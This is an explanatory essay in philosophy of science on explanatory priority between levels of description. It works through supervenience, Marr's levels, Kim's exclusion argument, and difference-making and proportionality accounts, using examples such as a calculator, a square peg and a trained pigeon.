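# Explanatory priority between high-level and low-level descriptions of one system

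## What does it mean to describe one system at two levels?

Many systems have more than one true description. A neuroscientist can describe a brain by the firing of its cells, and a psychologist can describe the same brain by what the person believes and wants. An engineer can describe a computer by its circuits or by the program it runs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers fixed during training, and a researcher can describe it by those numbers or by the procedure they together implement. Philosophers of science who study explanatory priority ask when one such description explains more than the other, whether either can explain the other, and how these questions differ from asking what causes what. Much of the debate has been about minds and brains, but a much simpler machine is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

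### One calculator, two descriptions

Someone presses 7, +, 5 and = on a pocket calculator, and the display shows 12. One account is that the key presses changed the voltages on certain wires, which switched transistors on and off. The transistors changed the voltages on further wires, and the last of these lit some segments of the display. Another account is that the calculator adds, and 7 + 5 is 12. Both accounts are true of the same device on the same occasion.

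Each account belongs to a level of description, which is a set of concepts and variables for stating facts about a system. The voltage level has words for volts, wires and transistors but none for a sum, while the arithmetical level has a word for a sum but none for those. The philosopher List (2022) gives much the same definition in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, and adds that scientists need different levels because they want to explain different things. For example, the concepts that explain photosynthesis don't help explain inflation.

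Engineers translate voltages into numbers by discarding information. On one common type of 5-volt chip, anything up to 1.5 volts counts as a 0 and anything from 3.5 volts upwards counts as a 1. The manufacturer doesn't guarantee how the chip will read voltages in between. Writing "1" for a wire leaves out whether it is at 4.1 volts or 4.8. Grouping lower-level states together and treating each group as one higher-level state is called coarse-graining. Four wires can hold a decimal digit, with 0111 standing for 7 and 0101 for 5.

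The digit on those four wires cannot change unless at least one voltage changes. Philosophers use the term supervenience for this relation, in which higher-level facts cannot differ unless lower-level facts differ. The reverse does not hold, since a voltage can drift a little without changing the digit. On a given occasion, a particular set of voltages, say 0.2, 4.8, 4.7 and 4.9, constitutes the 7, a relation called realization. The 7 is multiply realizable because other voltages or other materials could also realize it. The vision researcher Marr (1982) pointed out that a child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying where necessary, may be following the same procedure as the wires and transistors of a cash register. He also described a machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe.

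An intervention is a change that someone makes to one variable from outside the system, to see what else changes. Suppose an engineer uses a probe to lower the voltage on the last of the four wires from 4.9 volts to 4.2. The display still shows 12. If she instead lowers it to 0.3 volts before the calculator adds, 0111 becomes 0110, so the stored 7 becomes a 6 and the display shows 11. She cannot turn the 7 into a 6 without changing at least one voltage.

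The last term is explanandum, which means the fact to be explained, including what it is contrasted with. The philosopher of neuroscience Craver notes in *Levels* (2015) that people explain particular facts about an elephant, such as why it has large ears or how it circulates its blood, rather than the elephant itself. The question "Why does the display show 12?" is similarly incomplete, because it doesn't specify a contrast. Why it shows 12 rather than 13 is a question about addition, while why it shows 12 rather than a blank screen is a question about the battery. Why it shows 12 rather than 1100, the same number in binary, is a question about the designer, who expected customers to use decimal numbers.

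### A map from one set of states onto another

List (2019) formalizes this picture in *Levels*. Let L be the set of all possible low-level states of the system and H the set of all possible high-level states. A function σ: L → H assigns exactly one high-level state to every low-level state. Because σ is a function, two systems in the same low-level state must be in the same high-level state, which means that the high level supervenes on the low level. List also requires σ to be onto, so that at least one state in L realizes each state in H. If σ is many-to-one, several low-level states can realize the same high-level state, which is called multiple realizability. List's definition doesn't require multiple realizability, but it is nearly always present in the interesting cases.

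The states of the four wires can be counted if the engineer measures each wire to the nearest tenth of a volt between 0.0 and 5.0. Each wire then has 51 possible readings, so L has 51⁴ = 6,765,201 states. Sixteen of the 51 readings count as a 0 and sixteen as a 1, so each pattern of four 0s and 1s has 16⁴ = 65,536 realizers. Ten of the sixteen patterns stand for digits. H therefore has eleven members, the digits 0 to 9 and a state called "no digit", which covers the remaining 6.1 million or so voltage states. The supervenience base of a high-level fact E, written σ⁻¹(E), is the set of all low-level states that σ sends into E. The base of "the wires hold a 7" has 65,536 members, and the base of "the wires hold an odd digit" has five times as many.

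In List's system, levels can form a chain, because a map from voltages to bits followed by a map from bits to digits is itself a map from voltages to digits. But levels don't all have to belong to one chain. The total voltage across the four wires is also a coarse-graining of L. Two sets of voltages that both encode a 7 can have different totals, while a 5 and a 6 can have the same total. So neither the digit nor the total is higher than the other, although both are higher than the list of four voltages. List's own example is biology and geology, which are both higher than physics, though neither is higher than the other.

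He uses the framework for levels of reality as well as levels of description. The claim that the world itself comes in layers is more contentious than the claim that people describe it in different vocabularies, and most questions about explanation require only the weaker claim. The members of H can be groups of voltage states, or numbers that each pick out such a group.

Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on levels of explanation, object that levels of description in this framework's sense are too easy to produce. Dropping a decimal place from every measurement yields a new level but teaches nobody anything. An engineer could sort the voltage states by whether the reading on the third wire ends in an even digit, and σ would still be a function onto H, even though H would be useless. A map of List's kind therefore establishes that two descriptions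 fit together, but not that the higher one explains anything. A further criterion is needed to distinguish an explanatory description like "which digit" from one like "even on wire three".

### Two meanings of "higher"

People use "level" for so many purposes that Craver proposes asking anyone who uses it three questions: what sort of items are being ranked, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items on the same level. In one use, higher means later in a sequence, as with the late stages of visual processing or the "higher layers" of a neural network. Two other uses cause most of the problems.

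In the first sense of "level", a whole is higher than its parts. A calculator is higher than one of its transistors, and a hippocampus (a brain region important for memory) is higher than one of its cells. Craver adds that a part belongs to the hierarchy only if it contributes to what the whole is doing. Levels of this kind are therefore local to one hierarchy. A hippocampal cell is below the hippocampus, but it makes no sense to ask whether the cell is above or below a kidney.

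In the second use, levels rank the properties of a single item, or the descriptions people give of it. The calculator holds a 7 and also has certain voltages. Holding a 7 is the higher-level property because the voltages realize it. Craver calls these levels of realization, and List's map is a way to write them down.

The difference between part-whole relations and realization matters when someone claims that the higher level goes beyond the lower. A whole can obviously do things that none of its parts can. In Craver's example, two toothpicks, one laid across the other, can work as a lever, although neither can alone. Nor do the properties of a whole supervene on any single part, since a sand pile can get heavier while a given grain stays the same. Neither point carries over to realization. "A brain can do what neurons cannot" is trivially true if it means that no single neuron can do what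 the brain does. But that doesn't support the much stronger and doubtful claim that a brain can do something that all its neurons together, connected as they are, cannot.

List prefers the second use for his own reasons. Following the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, he notes that a slab of marble is made of smaller pieces of marble, yet nobody would call the slab a higher-level thing. A computer has both physical and computational properties, so asking which level the computer is on has no good answer. From here on, "higher" and "lower" refer to levels of realization. A low-level description in this sense can still mention parts. The voltage account of the calculator mentions wires, but it describes the whole calculator because it covers all the relevant wires and how they connect.

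### Marr's three levels

Marr's three levels, which he explained with the example of a cash register, are the best-known such scheme in the study of minds and machines.

The top level, which Marr called computational theory, states what the device does and why that is the right thing for it to do. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and buying something and returning it comes to zero. Marr says it is a theorem that these conditions define addition. That is a little too strong, since adding hours on a clock face, where 7 + 6 comes to 1, also satisfies all four. But the conditions of the task do narrow down which operation the machine performs, even without examining its mechanism.

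The middle level consists of a representation, which is a way of writing the numbers, and an algorithm, which is a step-by-step procedure for getting from input to output. Devices that are identical at the top level can differ at this one. To add 7 and 5, one machine converts them to binary, adds, and converts the result back to decimal. Another works only in decimal digits. It adds 7 and 5, finds that the result exceeds 9, writes a 2 and carries a 1. According to Marr, general-purpose computers mostly use the first method and pocket calculators the second. The bottom level is the hardware, which might be transistors or a child with a pencil.

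Marr held that the three levels constrain one another only loosely, and that some facts need explaining at only one or two of them. The physical mechanisms of the eye explain the afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that flips between two orientations as one looks at it, is harder to assign to a single level. The brain presumably contains a network with two stable states, but Marr thought few people would accept an explanation that left out the two equally plausible solid shapes the drawing could depict. His most famous remark compares studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, where the shape of the feathers makes no sense without aerodynamics. The analogy does not rule out that some questions are best answered by studying the feathers.

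A description of how a system computes something can change while the description of what it computes stays the same. David Marr's work with Tomaso Poggio on stereo vision, the matching of the images from the two eyes, is an example. They devised an algorithm for this matching, but replaced it with another after experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use the first. Their account of what stereo vision computes did not change.

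The number of levels need not be three. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) listed four, with a separate level between the algorithm and the hardware for the mechanisms that carry out the algorithm.

Craver classes Marr's levels as levels of realization, and this seems right. Hardware, algorithm and computation are three descriptions of one machine, in which the hardware realizes the algorithm and the algorithm realizes the computation. When the machine adds, the algorithm is neither a component of the addition nor an early stage of it. But Craver says an algorithm realizes a computation only in the right context. The logarithm of a quotient is the difference of two logarithms, so a machine that only subtracts can divide 35 by 5 if its users enter logarithms and read the answer as a logarithm. Its internal workings are the same whether people use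 it to subtract or to divide. L in List's map therefore sometimes has to include facts about how people use a device, and a map from the state of the hardware alone to what it computes may not exist.

### When one description has priority

Robertson and Wilson suggest thinking of levels of explanation as classes of answers to why-questions. They describe a child who asks why something is so, understands the answer, and asks the same question again. More detail of the same sort will not satisfy her, because she wants an answer at a different level. If both answers are true, the question of explanatory priority is whether one of them comes first.

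For a given explanandum, description A has explanatory priority over description B when A explains something that B leaves unexplained and B adds nothing to A. A shorter name for this relation is hegemony. Philosophers do not seem to have a settled use of the word in this sense, so this is a working definition, and others might reasonably define it differently.

Which description has priority in this sense depends on what is being explained. Suppose the calculator's display shows 12, but faintly. A falling battery voltage explains the faintness and the fact that the calculator adds does not, so the voltage description has priority. Now suppose we want to explain why this calculator and another maker's, with quite different circuits, both show 12 for 7 + 5. There is a plausible case that "they both add" has priority here, because a history of the voltages in each machine would leave their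 agreement looking like a coincidence.

Often neither description has explanatory priority, because each explains something the other doesn't. For example, someone enters 7 + 5 on a calculator with a worn keypad, and the display shows 82. The contact under the 7 bounced and registered one press twice, so the calculator added 5 to 77. The electronics explain the extra 7, and the arithmetic explains why the result was 82. The definition of priority also doesn't settle cases where two descriptions explain exactly the same things.

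Robertson and Wilson might be read as denying that priority ever occurs, since they hold that explanations at different levels typically complement each other and that complete understanding of a phenomenon takes all of them. Their example is a bushfire. A lightning strike explains it at the level of weather, and climate change explains it at the level of climate. Their view is compatible with priority, though, once the question specifies a contrast. The lightning strike may be enough to explain why the fire began that afternoon and not the next, but it has almost no bearing on why the region has had so many more fires than it had a generation ago. A full understanding of the fire includes both facts, and each can still have one description that comes first. The phrase "adds nothing" obscures a harder problem, which is that an explanation may add something for one person that another already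 knows.

### Three questions that sound alike

Disputes about levels often run together three questions that can have different answers. They are easiest to see with the calculator.

1. Which level explains an event? The event might be the display showing 12, and the candidates are the voltages and the arithmetic. Explanatory priority, as defined above, is an answer to this question.
2. Does one level explain the other? Here the explanandum is itself a fact about a level, such as the fact that this arrangement of circuits adds at all. Supervenience makes it tempting to answer yes straight away, on the grounds that the voltages settle everything else, but List argues that supervenience does not guarantee that anyone can translate the higher-level description into the lower-level one.
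3. Does one level cause events at the other? Had the user pressed × and not +, different currents would have flowed, and one might conclude that the arithmetic pushes electrons about. Kim's exclusion argument is the standard challenge to that idea: if the earlier physical state was already a sufficient cause, there seems to be no work left for the arithmetic.

Craver borrows an example of confusing the second and third questions from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. An early edition of the Betty Crocker cookbook apparently described a microwave oven as exciting the molecules in soup, which then rub together and heat the soup by friction. This treats the motion of the molecules as a cause and the heat as its effect. In fact, the soup's temperature consists in the average kinetic energy of its molecules, so once they are moving faster, the soup is already warmer. The two levels are connected,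 but not as cause and effect. The motion of the molecules is still a good explanation of why the soup melts butter.

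## Does one level cause what happens at the other?

A woman chooses coffee over tea, and her hand moves to the coffee. If someone asks why certain muscle fibres in her arm contracted just then, "because she chose the coffee" is a good answer. It explains what the cells did by citing her choice, which can make it seem that the choice acted on the cells from a higher level.

That conclusion confuses the choice's relation to the neural activity that realizes it with the choice's relation to the arm movement. The choice and the neural activity occur at the same time, while the arm moves a moment later. Someone could hold that the choice causes the movement without holding that it causes the neural activity.

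Neuroscientists have some idea of what such a realizer looks like. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies use an experiment in which Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded single neurons in a region of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach for a target, such as a piece of fruit. A program used the neurons' average firing rates, in spikes per second, to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Its accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Very different sequences of spikes can have the same average rate, so a monkey's intention to reach for the fruit is multiply realizable.

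### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim argued that the choice does not cause the movement either, unless it simply is the neural activity. His target was non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states are distinct from physical states, supervene on them, and still cause things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls his argument the leading objection to that view. List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, set out a version of it, which needs three premises:

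1. Distinctness. The choice supervenes on a neural state but is not identical to it. The usual reason is multiple realizability: if many neural states can realize the choice of coffee, the choice cannot be the same thing as any one of them.
2. Closure. If a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
3. Exclusion. An event with a sufficient physical cause has no other cause at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination. Two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment overdetermine the death.

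Now suppose that the choice causes the hand to move. By closure, some physical state at that moment was sufficient for the movement, and the obvious candidate is the neural state that realizes the choice. By distinctness, that state is not the choice. By exclusion, the choice therefore does not cause the movement, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning applies to any other physical effect the choice might have, so the choice has no physical effects.

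Overdetermination is a poor model of how a choice and the neural state that realizes it cause a movement. When two assassins shoot the same victim at once, either could have fired without the other, but the neural state cannot occur without the choice. It would also be strange if every voluntary movement had two independent causes that always coincided.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up a premise, and Kim gave up the premise that the choice is distinct from the neural activity. If the two are identical, the choice causes whatever the neural activity causes. He made an exception for qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Earley notes in *How Philosophy of Mind Needs Philosophy of Chemistry* that Kim's approach leaves qualia as epiphenomena, which have causes but no effects.

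The physicist Sean Carroll gives a physicist's version of closure in *Downward Causation*. He points out that a description of the world in terms of atoms and forces has as many equations as unknowns, so any question in those terms has a unique answer in the same terms. If choices exerted a further influence, they would add constraints, and in general no solution would satisfy them all. Carroll regards the two descriptions as parallel vocabularies, each with its own rules, and does not conclude that choices are unreal. He thinks people get into trouble only when they mix the vocabularies, for example by asking what effect their feelings have on their protons.

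If the exclusion argument works against choices, it seems to work against neurons too. The philosopher Ned Block observed that the same reasoning would drain causation from biology into chemistry, and so on indefinitely. Kim replied, in a passage Earley quotes, that biology and the larger-scale parts of chemistry and physics are not causally closed, and that only microphysics is likely to be. If he is right, neurons do not exclude the choice, but particles exclude both the choice and the neurons, unless each is identical to something microphysical. So the argument does not support replacing psychological causes with neural ones and stopping there.

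### What tennis does to a muscle cell

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, consider the other relation, between what a whole does and what its parts do at the same time. Their levels are part-whole levels, but they compare the activity of the whole with the organized activity of all its parts together. That relation is close enough to realization for their argument to apply to realization too.

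In Craver and Bechtel's best example, a man called Hal starts a game of tennis, and his muscle cells very soon begin using more glucose because he is playing. The steps they trace are all ordinary causation among cells and molecules, although the case looks like a person acting on his own molecules. Nerve signals make the muscles contract, which uses up ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. This leaves more of another molecule, ADP, which can accept phosphate from the last stage of glucose breakdown, and that allows the earlier stages to proceed. The signals where nerve meets muscle are part of what Hal's playing consists in, so they are not an effect of it.

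Craver and Bechtel call this a mechanistically mediated effect. It combines constitution, which relates one level to another, with causation, which stays within a level. The same analysis applies from the bottom up. Suppose a general has a heart attack, her heart stops delivering oxygen, and her other tissues cease to function. That failure is her death, not a cause of it. A virus that kills the general is a different case because it is not one of her parts, and there is nothing puzzling about a small thing affecting a large one.

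One could extend the word "cause" to cover constitution, but constitution lacks several features that people expect of causation. Causes are usually wholly distinct from their effects and come before them. Causation also tends to run one way. For example, the height of the sun fixes the length of a shadow, but the shadow has no effect on the sun. A whole, by contrast, overlaps with its parts, exists at the same time and changes when they do. Craver and Bechtel admit that none of this is decisive, since philosophers have disputed each condition. I suggest that redundancy would be a better reason for their view that the relation isn't causal.

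Once someone has listed the cellular causes and said what playing tennis consists in, the claim that the whole also acted on its parts adds no information.

In the café, then, the choice consists in the neural activity that realizes it, so it does not cause that activity. The activity then causes other neurons to fire and muscles to contract. Whether the choice also causes the movement remains open, because Craver and Bechtel assume that higher-level causes exist and set aside the challenges to that assumption.

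### Changing the whole changes the parts

Causation between levels seems plausible because scientists study the relation between a whole and its parts with the same methods they use to study causes. They damage or stimulate a brain region and see whether memory changes. They also give someone a memory task and measure blood flow in the brain. Craver and Bechtel point out that it is unusual for interventions on causes and effects to work in both directions, since one cannot generally alter a cause by intervening on its effect. If the relation is constitution, we should expect interventions to work in both directions. Nobody can change a person's choice without changing some of that person's neurons, just as nobody can change the calculator's stored digit without changing its voltages.

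This makes it hard to test whether the choice causes the later movement. A clean test of whether one thing causes another changes the first without changing anything else that could affect the second by a separate route. Suppose a psychologist pays half her volunteers to choose tea, and they reach for the tea. She has changed both their choices and the neural states that realize them. No better experiment could vary the choice while holding the whole neural state fixed, because supervenience rules that out. She cannot decide from her data whether a test should require holding it fixed. The choice passes easily without that requirement, but no higher-level state in any science can pass with it.

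The reverse experiment is possible in principle. Multiple realizability means an experimenter could keep the choice the same and vary the neural state that realizes it.

### How a choice can exclude its own realizer

List and Menzies use this asymmetry. They treat causes as difference-makers, so C causes E if two conditionals are true: if C were to occur, E would occur, and if C were not to occur, E would not occur. To assess a conditional, one considers the possible situations where its "if" clause is true, picks out those most similar to the actual situation, and checks whether the "then" clause is true in all of them.

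A monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit and does so. It reaches if it has the intention and doesn't if it lacks it, so the intention is a cause. The exact pattern of spikes that realized the intention was also sufficient for the reach. But if that pattern had not occurred, the most similar alternative is probably one in which a few spikes came slightly earlier or later, and the monkey would still have intended to reach for the fruit and done so. The reach therefore didn't depend on the exact pattern, so the pattern did not cause it.

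On this account Kim's third premise is false, since the reach has both a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental cause at the same time. The exact pattern includes details that make no difference, which violates the proportionality requirement. List and Menzies give a parallel case in which boiling water breaks a flask. The molecules' exact motions were sufficient to break it, but the boiling made the difference, because slightly different motions would have broken it too.

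List and Menzies then consider a revised exclusion principle, on which a higher-level state M and its realizer N are never both difference-making causes of the same effect B. They prove that the principle holds for some systems but not others. In the table, "closest" means most similar to the actual situation.

| Condition | Cause of B |
|---|---|
| M makes a difference to B, and B still occurs in some of the closest situations without N in which M is present | M only (downwards exclusion) |
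| M makes a difference to B, and B occurs in none of the closest situations without N in which M is present | Both M and N |
| N makes a difference to B, and either B is absent in some of the closest situations with M but without N, or B occurs in some of the closest situations without M | N only (upwards exclusion) |

List and Menzies call the causal relation in the first row realization-insensitive because the effect still occurs under small changes in how M is realized. For the last row, they imagine a monkey that makes a highly specific movement only when one particular firing pattern realizes its intention. Other realizers of the same intention would not produce the movement, so the pattern causes it, not the intention.

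One technical assumption affects the last row. In David Lewis's standard theory of such conditionals, no other situation is as similar to the actual one as it is to itself, so "If C were to occur, E would occur" is automatically true whenever C and E both actually occur. The woman's wanting some drink or other would then count as a cause of her reaching for the coffee, even though she might easily have wanted a drink and picked tea. List and Menzies avoid this result by allowing other situations to tie with the actual one. Downwards exclusion doesn't depend on this change.

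Whether the intention excludes the firing pattern as a cause depends on which situations are closest. If the monkey had changed its mind in the closest situations without that exact firing pattern, the pattern would pass both tests and count as a cause alongside the intention. List and Menzies accept that similarity varies with context. They suggest that scientists who make higher-level causal claims typically expect those claims to remain true when the realizer changes, which would make downwards exclusion common. The proof does not establish this claim about scientific practice.

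List and Menzies rule out the exact sequence of spikes as a cause of the reach, but a neuroscientist can still give a neural cause. Average firing rate is a neural property too, and small shifts in the timing of spikes barely change it. Since each intention in Andersen's experiment went with a distinctive pattern of average rates, that pattern should pass the two tests about as well as the intention does.

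List and Menzies's account bears on a popular argument against free will. The neuroscientist Sam Harris wrote in 2012 that events in his brain had made his choice of coffee over tea for him. In 2007 John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues used brain scans to predict, 7 to 10 seconds before people acted, which of two actions they would choose. List and Menzies reply that a sceptic needs to find neural difference-makers for all actions, not just neural states sufficient for them. The scans also measured activity from before the choice. An earlier brain state can cause a choice that then causes a movement, so predicting the choice does not by itself show that the choice had no effect.

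### Kim's reply: causes produce their effects

Kim would have rejected the monkey as a counterexample. He understood causation as production, in which a cause generates its effect, and he thought this a stronger relation than the dependence that the two conditionals describe. On his view, the particular molecules that struck the flask broke it, even though other molecules could have done the same.

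List and Menzies object that nobody has explained what production is. Kim referred to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who treated it as a basic notion that needs no analysis. One way to make it precise is that a cause produces an effect if the effect would follow it under a wide range of background conditions, but by that definition a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to become pregnant. List and Menzies add that randomized experiments provide evidence about what makes a difference, and that people need to know what makes a difference if they want to control anything.

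These are good reasons to use difference-making when explaining or controlling behaviour, but they don't show that production is an illusion. Someone who asks where the energy that moved the arm came from is asking about something like production. Kim's argument may therefore succeed for production and fail for difference-making. If so, the two sides disagree more about what "cause" means than about choices.

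### Elder on "hegemonic" physicalism

Elder (2000), in *Physicalism and the fallacy of composition*, questions whether the lower-level cause exists. He begins with a species of antelope in which a mutation alters some members' haemoglobin. These antelopes can forage at altitudes where the others cannot, so they reproduce faster and the gene spreads. Physicalists, in Elder's sense, hold that one enormous collection of particle events realizes the foraging, another realizes the extra births, and the first causes the second by physical law.

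Elder distinguishes two forms of physicalism. Modest physicalists hold only that microphysics can retrace any causal transaction reported in biology or psychology. The stronger, "hegemonic" form gives the microphysical account priority. Explanatory hegemony, by contrast, can belong to either level.

Elder's objection applies to both forms. He grants that individual events in the first collection cause individual events in the second. But it does not follow that the first collection as a whole causes anything, and he finds that idea unbelievable. He concludes that the causes biologists report can be traced only at the biological level.

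The inference Elder attacks, from what is true of each member to what is true of the group, is invalid in general. Everyone in a crowd has a mother, but the crowd does not. Some inferences of this kind are valid, though. If twenty painters each paint a different wall, together they have painted twenty walls. Elder needs a reason to think that causing is more like having a mother than like painting walls. The difference-making account provides one, since a slightly different collection of particle events would also have led to the extra births. Someone who thinks of causation as production will probably see only many small productions that add up to a large one.

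### Yates's case for real downward causation

Yates (2024), in *From Multilevel Explanation to Downward Causation*, thinks that defenders of higher-level causes have conceded too much. He is now inclined to agree with Kim that accounts like List and Menzies's are a free lunch. He argues from elementary physics that higher-level properties do causal work even in a world made entirely of particles and fundamental forces.

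Two positive charges are at fixed distances from a point X. One produces an electric field of strength 3 at X, in some unit, and the other a field of strength 4. The combined strength is 7 if the fields point the same way, 5 if they are at right angles, and 1 if they point in opposite directions. In general, the combined strength E satisfies E² = E₁² + E₂² + 2E₁E₂ cos θ, where E₁ and E₂ are the strengths of the two fields and θ is the angle between them. Moving one charge in a circle around X doesn't change the strength of its field at X, but it changes the angle and therefore the acceleration of any charged particle placed there.

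Yates calls the angles the geometric structure of the arrangement. He counts this structure as a higher-level property because the distances among the two charges and X realize it, and many different sets of distances can realize the same angles. As one charge circles X, only the distance between the two charges changes. According to Yates, that distance affects the field only because, given the other two distances, it fixes the angle. If he is right, a full causal explanation of the particle's acceleration has to cite properties at two levels.

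Yates reconciles this with a strong version of closure, on which the basic physical properties of a cause supply all the powers needed to bring about its effect. But he rejects the further assumption that a property can contribute causally only by supplying powers. A knife has the power to cut butter but exercises it only when someone brings the two together in the right way. Similarly, charges have the power to accelerate a particle, and their geometric structure is one of the conditions under which they exercise it. He regards the structure's role as downward causation.

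One difficulty is that the strength of the field can be calculated without the angle. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances from the charges to X, and d is the distance between the charges, then cos θ = (r₁² + r₂² − d²) / (2r₁r₂). Substituting this into the earlier formula gives the strength in terms of charges and distances alone. Yates could reply that the new formula is opaque until one notices the angle hidden in it. That seems right, but it shows which description explains better, and his argument is about what causes what.

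Yates raises the objection that the charges and distances may explain the acceleration, while geometry explains only why they explain it. He says he cannot refute this, but he replies that a physicist needs geometry to predict the acceleration, and that it would be odd if a property were necessary for predicting an event but played no part in explaining it. The formula without the angle also weakens that reply.

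Even if Yates is right about charges, nobody has shown that choosing coffee is related to the firing of neurons as an angle is related to the charges. He thinks the argument extends naturally to chemistry, where the shape of a molecule matters a great deal. For neuroscience, he has suggested that the relative timing of oscillations in groups of neurons might play a role like that of an angle, though he calls the comparison a vast oversimplification.

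### Explanation without a push

A claim of explanatory priority does not depend on how these disputes are resolved, because the definition of priority does not require one level to influence the other. Robertson and Wilson describe a common picture in metaphysics in which causation connects events "horizontally", while grounding, the relation in which some facts hold in virtue of others, connects levels "vertically". An explanation can cite either relation.

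Some good explanations of an event don't name what produced it. For example, the fact that two calculators with different circuits both add explains why their displays agree, even if every electron in both machines moved only because of the forces on it. So if a defender of Kim argues that the choice cannot explain anything because it causes nothing, the conclusion doesn't follow.

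## When does the higher-level description explain more?

Philosophers of science have come to accept that the best explanation of an event need not be in terms of fundamental physics. Robertson and Wilson call this view orthodox and list several virtues that philosophers claim for higher-level explanations, such as being better proportioned to their effects, deeper, more abstract, or easier to compute with. Not all of these virtues support explanatory priority, since an explanation can be easier to use without explaining more. The examples of a wooden peg and a computer built from dominoes help identify the reasons that do support it.

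### A square peg and a round hole

A board has two holes, a square 1 inch on each side and a circle 1 inch across. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. The example comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, with measurements from Sober (1999), *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*.

Geometry explains why the peg fits through the square hole but not the round one. The peg is slightly narrower than the square hole, but each of its faces measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for the round hole. Tilting the peg doesn't help, because any flat slice through its centre has an area of at least 0.88 square inches, and the round hole has an area of 0.79. The peg and the board are rigid, so neither deforms.

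The rival explanation starts from the exact atomic structure of the peg and the board. In *Levels of Explanation Reconceived*, Potochnik (2010) describes it as computing all the possible trajectories of the atoms and finding that the peg never passes through the round hole but does pass through the square one. Putnam granted that a physicist could deduce the result this way, but he denied that the deduction would explain it. According to Lugg in *Putnam on reductionism*, his reason was that an explanation has to bring out the relevant features of a situation and not bury them in irrelevant information. The peg's width follows from the positions of its particles, but a list of those positions doesn't show that width is the relevant feature.

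Lugg replies that one could equally count every such deduction as an explanation and say that only some explanations are revealing. Sober agrees that Putnam goes too far, since giving someone more detail than they want is different from failing to explain. He contrasts citing the particles with saying that the peg sticks because it is green. The particles clearly have a causal bearing on the result, whereas the colour has none.

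The peg still goes through only the square hole if we repaint it, or if we rearrange its particles while keeping its size, shape and rigidity. This test seems to put the particles in the same category as the colour, but it gives no good reason to deny that the particles are causes. As Sober points out, we can't run the test in the other direction, because supervenience rules out changing the peg's shape while keeping every particle where it is.

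The geometrical description can have explanatory priority even if the particle description is a good explanation. Putnam, by contrast, said he did not care whether people called the particle description a terrible explanation or no explanation at all.

### Is a more general explanation a better one?

Putnam thought the geometrical explanation was better because it is more general. If someone replaces the wooden peg with an aluminium one of the same size, the physicist has to start again with a new list of particles, but the geometrical explanation stays the same. Putnam cited the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who held that a good explanation is "invariant under small perturbations of the assumptions".

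Garfinkel's example is the death of a rabbit. One explanation is that the rabbit came within reach of a particular fox, and another is that the area had many foxes. If the rabbit had taken a different path that afternoon, it would have avoided that fox, but another would probably have caught it before long. The number of foxes therefore better explains why the rabbit died rather than survived the season, while the encounter better explains why it died that afternoon.

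Sober doubts that generality makes an explanation objectively better. Scientists want depth as well as breadth, and many would find it more illuminating to learn how two different causes lead to the same effect than to learn that the causes have something in common. Sober accepts that unity matters when scientists are deciding what to believe, because a theory that unifies different phenomena often predicts better. But the dispute about the peg assumes that both explanations are true, and Sober thinks that choosing between them is then a matter of taste.

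He supports this with the example of smoking and lung cancer. Suppose that every cigarette contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂. The probability of cancer given smoking is then a weighted average:

Pr(cancer | smoking) = Pr(cancer | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | smoking) + Pr(cancer | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | smoking).

Suppose, for illustration, that carcinogen A₁ carries a 20% risk of cancer and A₂ a 5% risk, and that 60% of smokers inhale A₁ and the rest inhale A₂. The average risk is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%, which is wrong for both groups. The two carcinogens might also cause different tumours that respond to different treatments. Putnam's argument seems to imply that "she inhaled A₁" is at best a terrible explanation of a patient's cancer, because "she smoked" is more general. Sober is surely right to reject this conclusion.

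But the smoking and peg cases differ objectively. Once we know the peg's size, shape and rigidity, its particles make no further difference to which hole it goes through, whereas even when we know that a woman smokes, her risk still depends on which carcinogen she inhales.

Generality can also make an explanation worse. Potochnik gives the example of a room that gets dark. The most general explanation is that someone turned off the light, or the bulb burned out, or night fell, or someone drew the curtains, or a storm gathered, and so on. This list covers every case but hardly explains why this particular room got dark.

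### Enough detail, but no more

The philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea of proportionality avoids both problems, because it requires an explanation to cite all and only the details that make a difference to what is being explained. His best-known example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red and nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet card and pecks. "Because the card was red" seems a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet".

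James Woodward, another philosopher, built proportionality into his interventionist account of causal explanation. On this account, X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, quotes his version of the condition, which has two parts:

- The description of the cause should convey accurate information about when the effect would have been different.
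- It should not distinguish between states of the cause that lead to the same effect.

"Scarlet rather than not scarlet" fails the first part because it wrongly implies that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson card. A chart of every shade fails the second because it separates scarlet from crimson, although the pigeon pecks at both. "Red rather than not red" passes both parts.

Proportionality doesn't always favour the higher level. If the trainer had taught the pigeon to peck only at scarlet, "red" would be too coarse. Sober's smoker is a real case of this kind, since "she smoked" groups two carcinogens with different effects.

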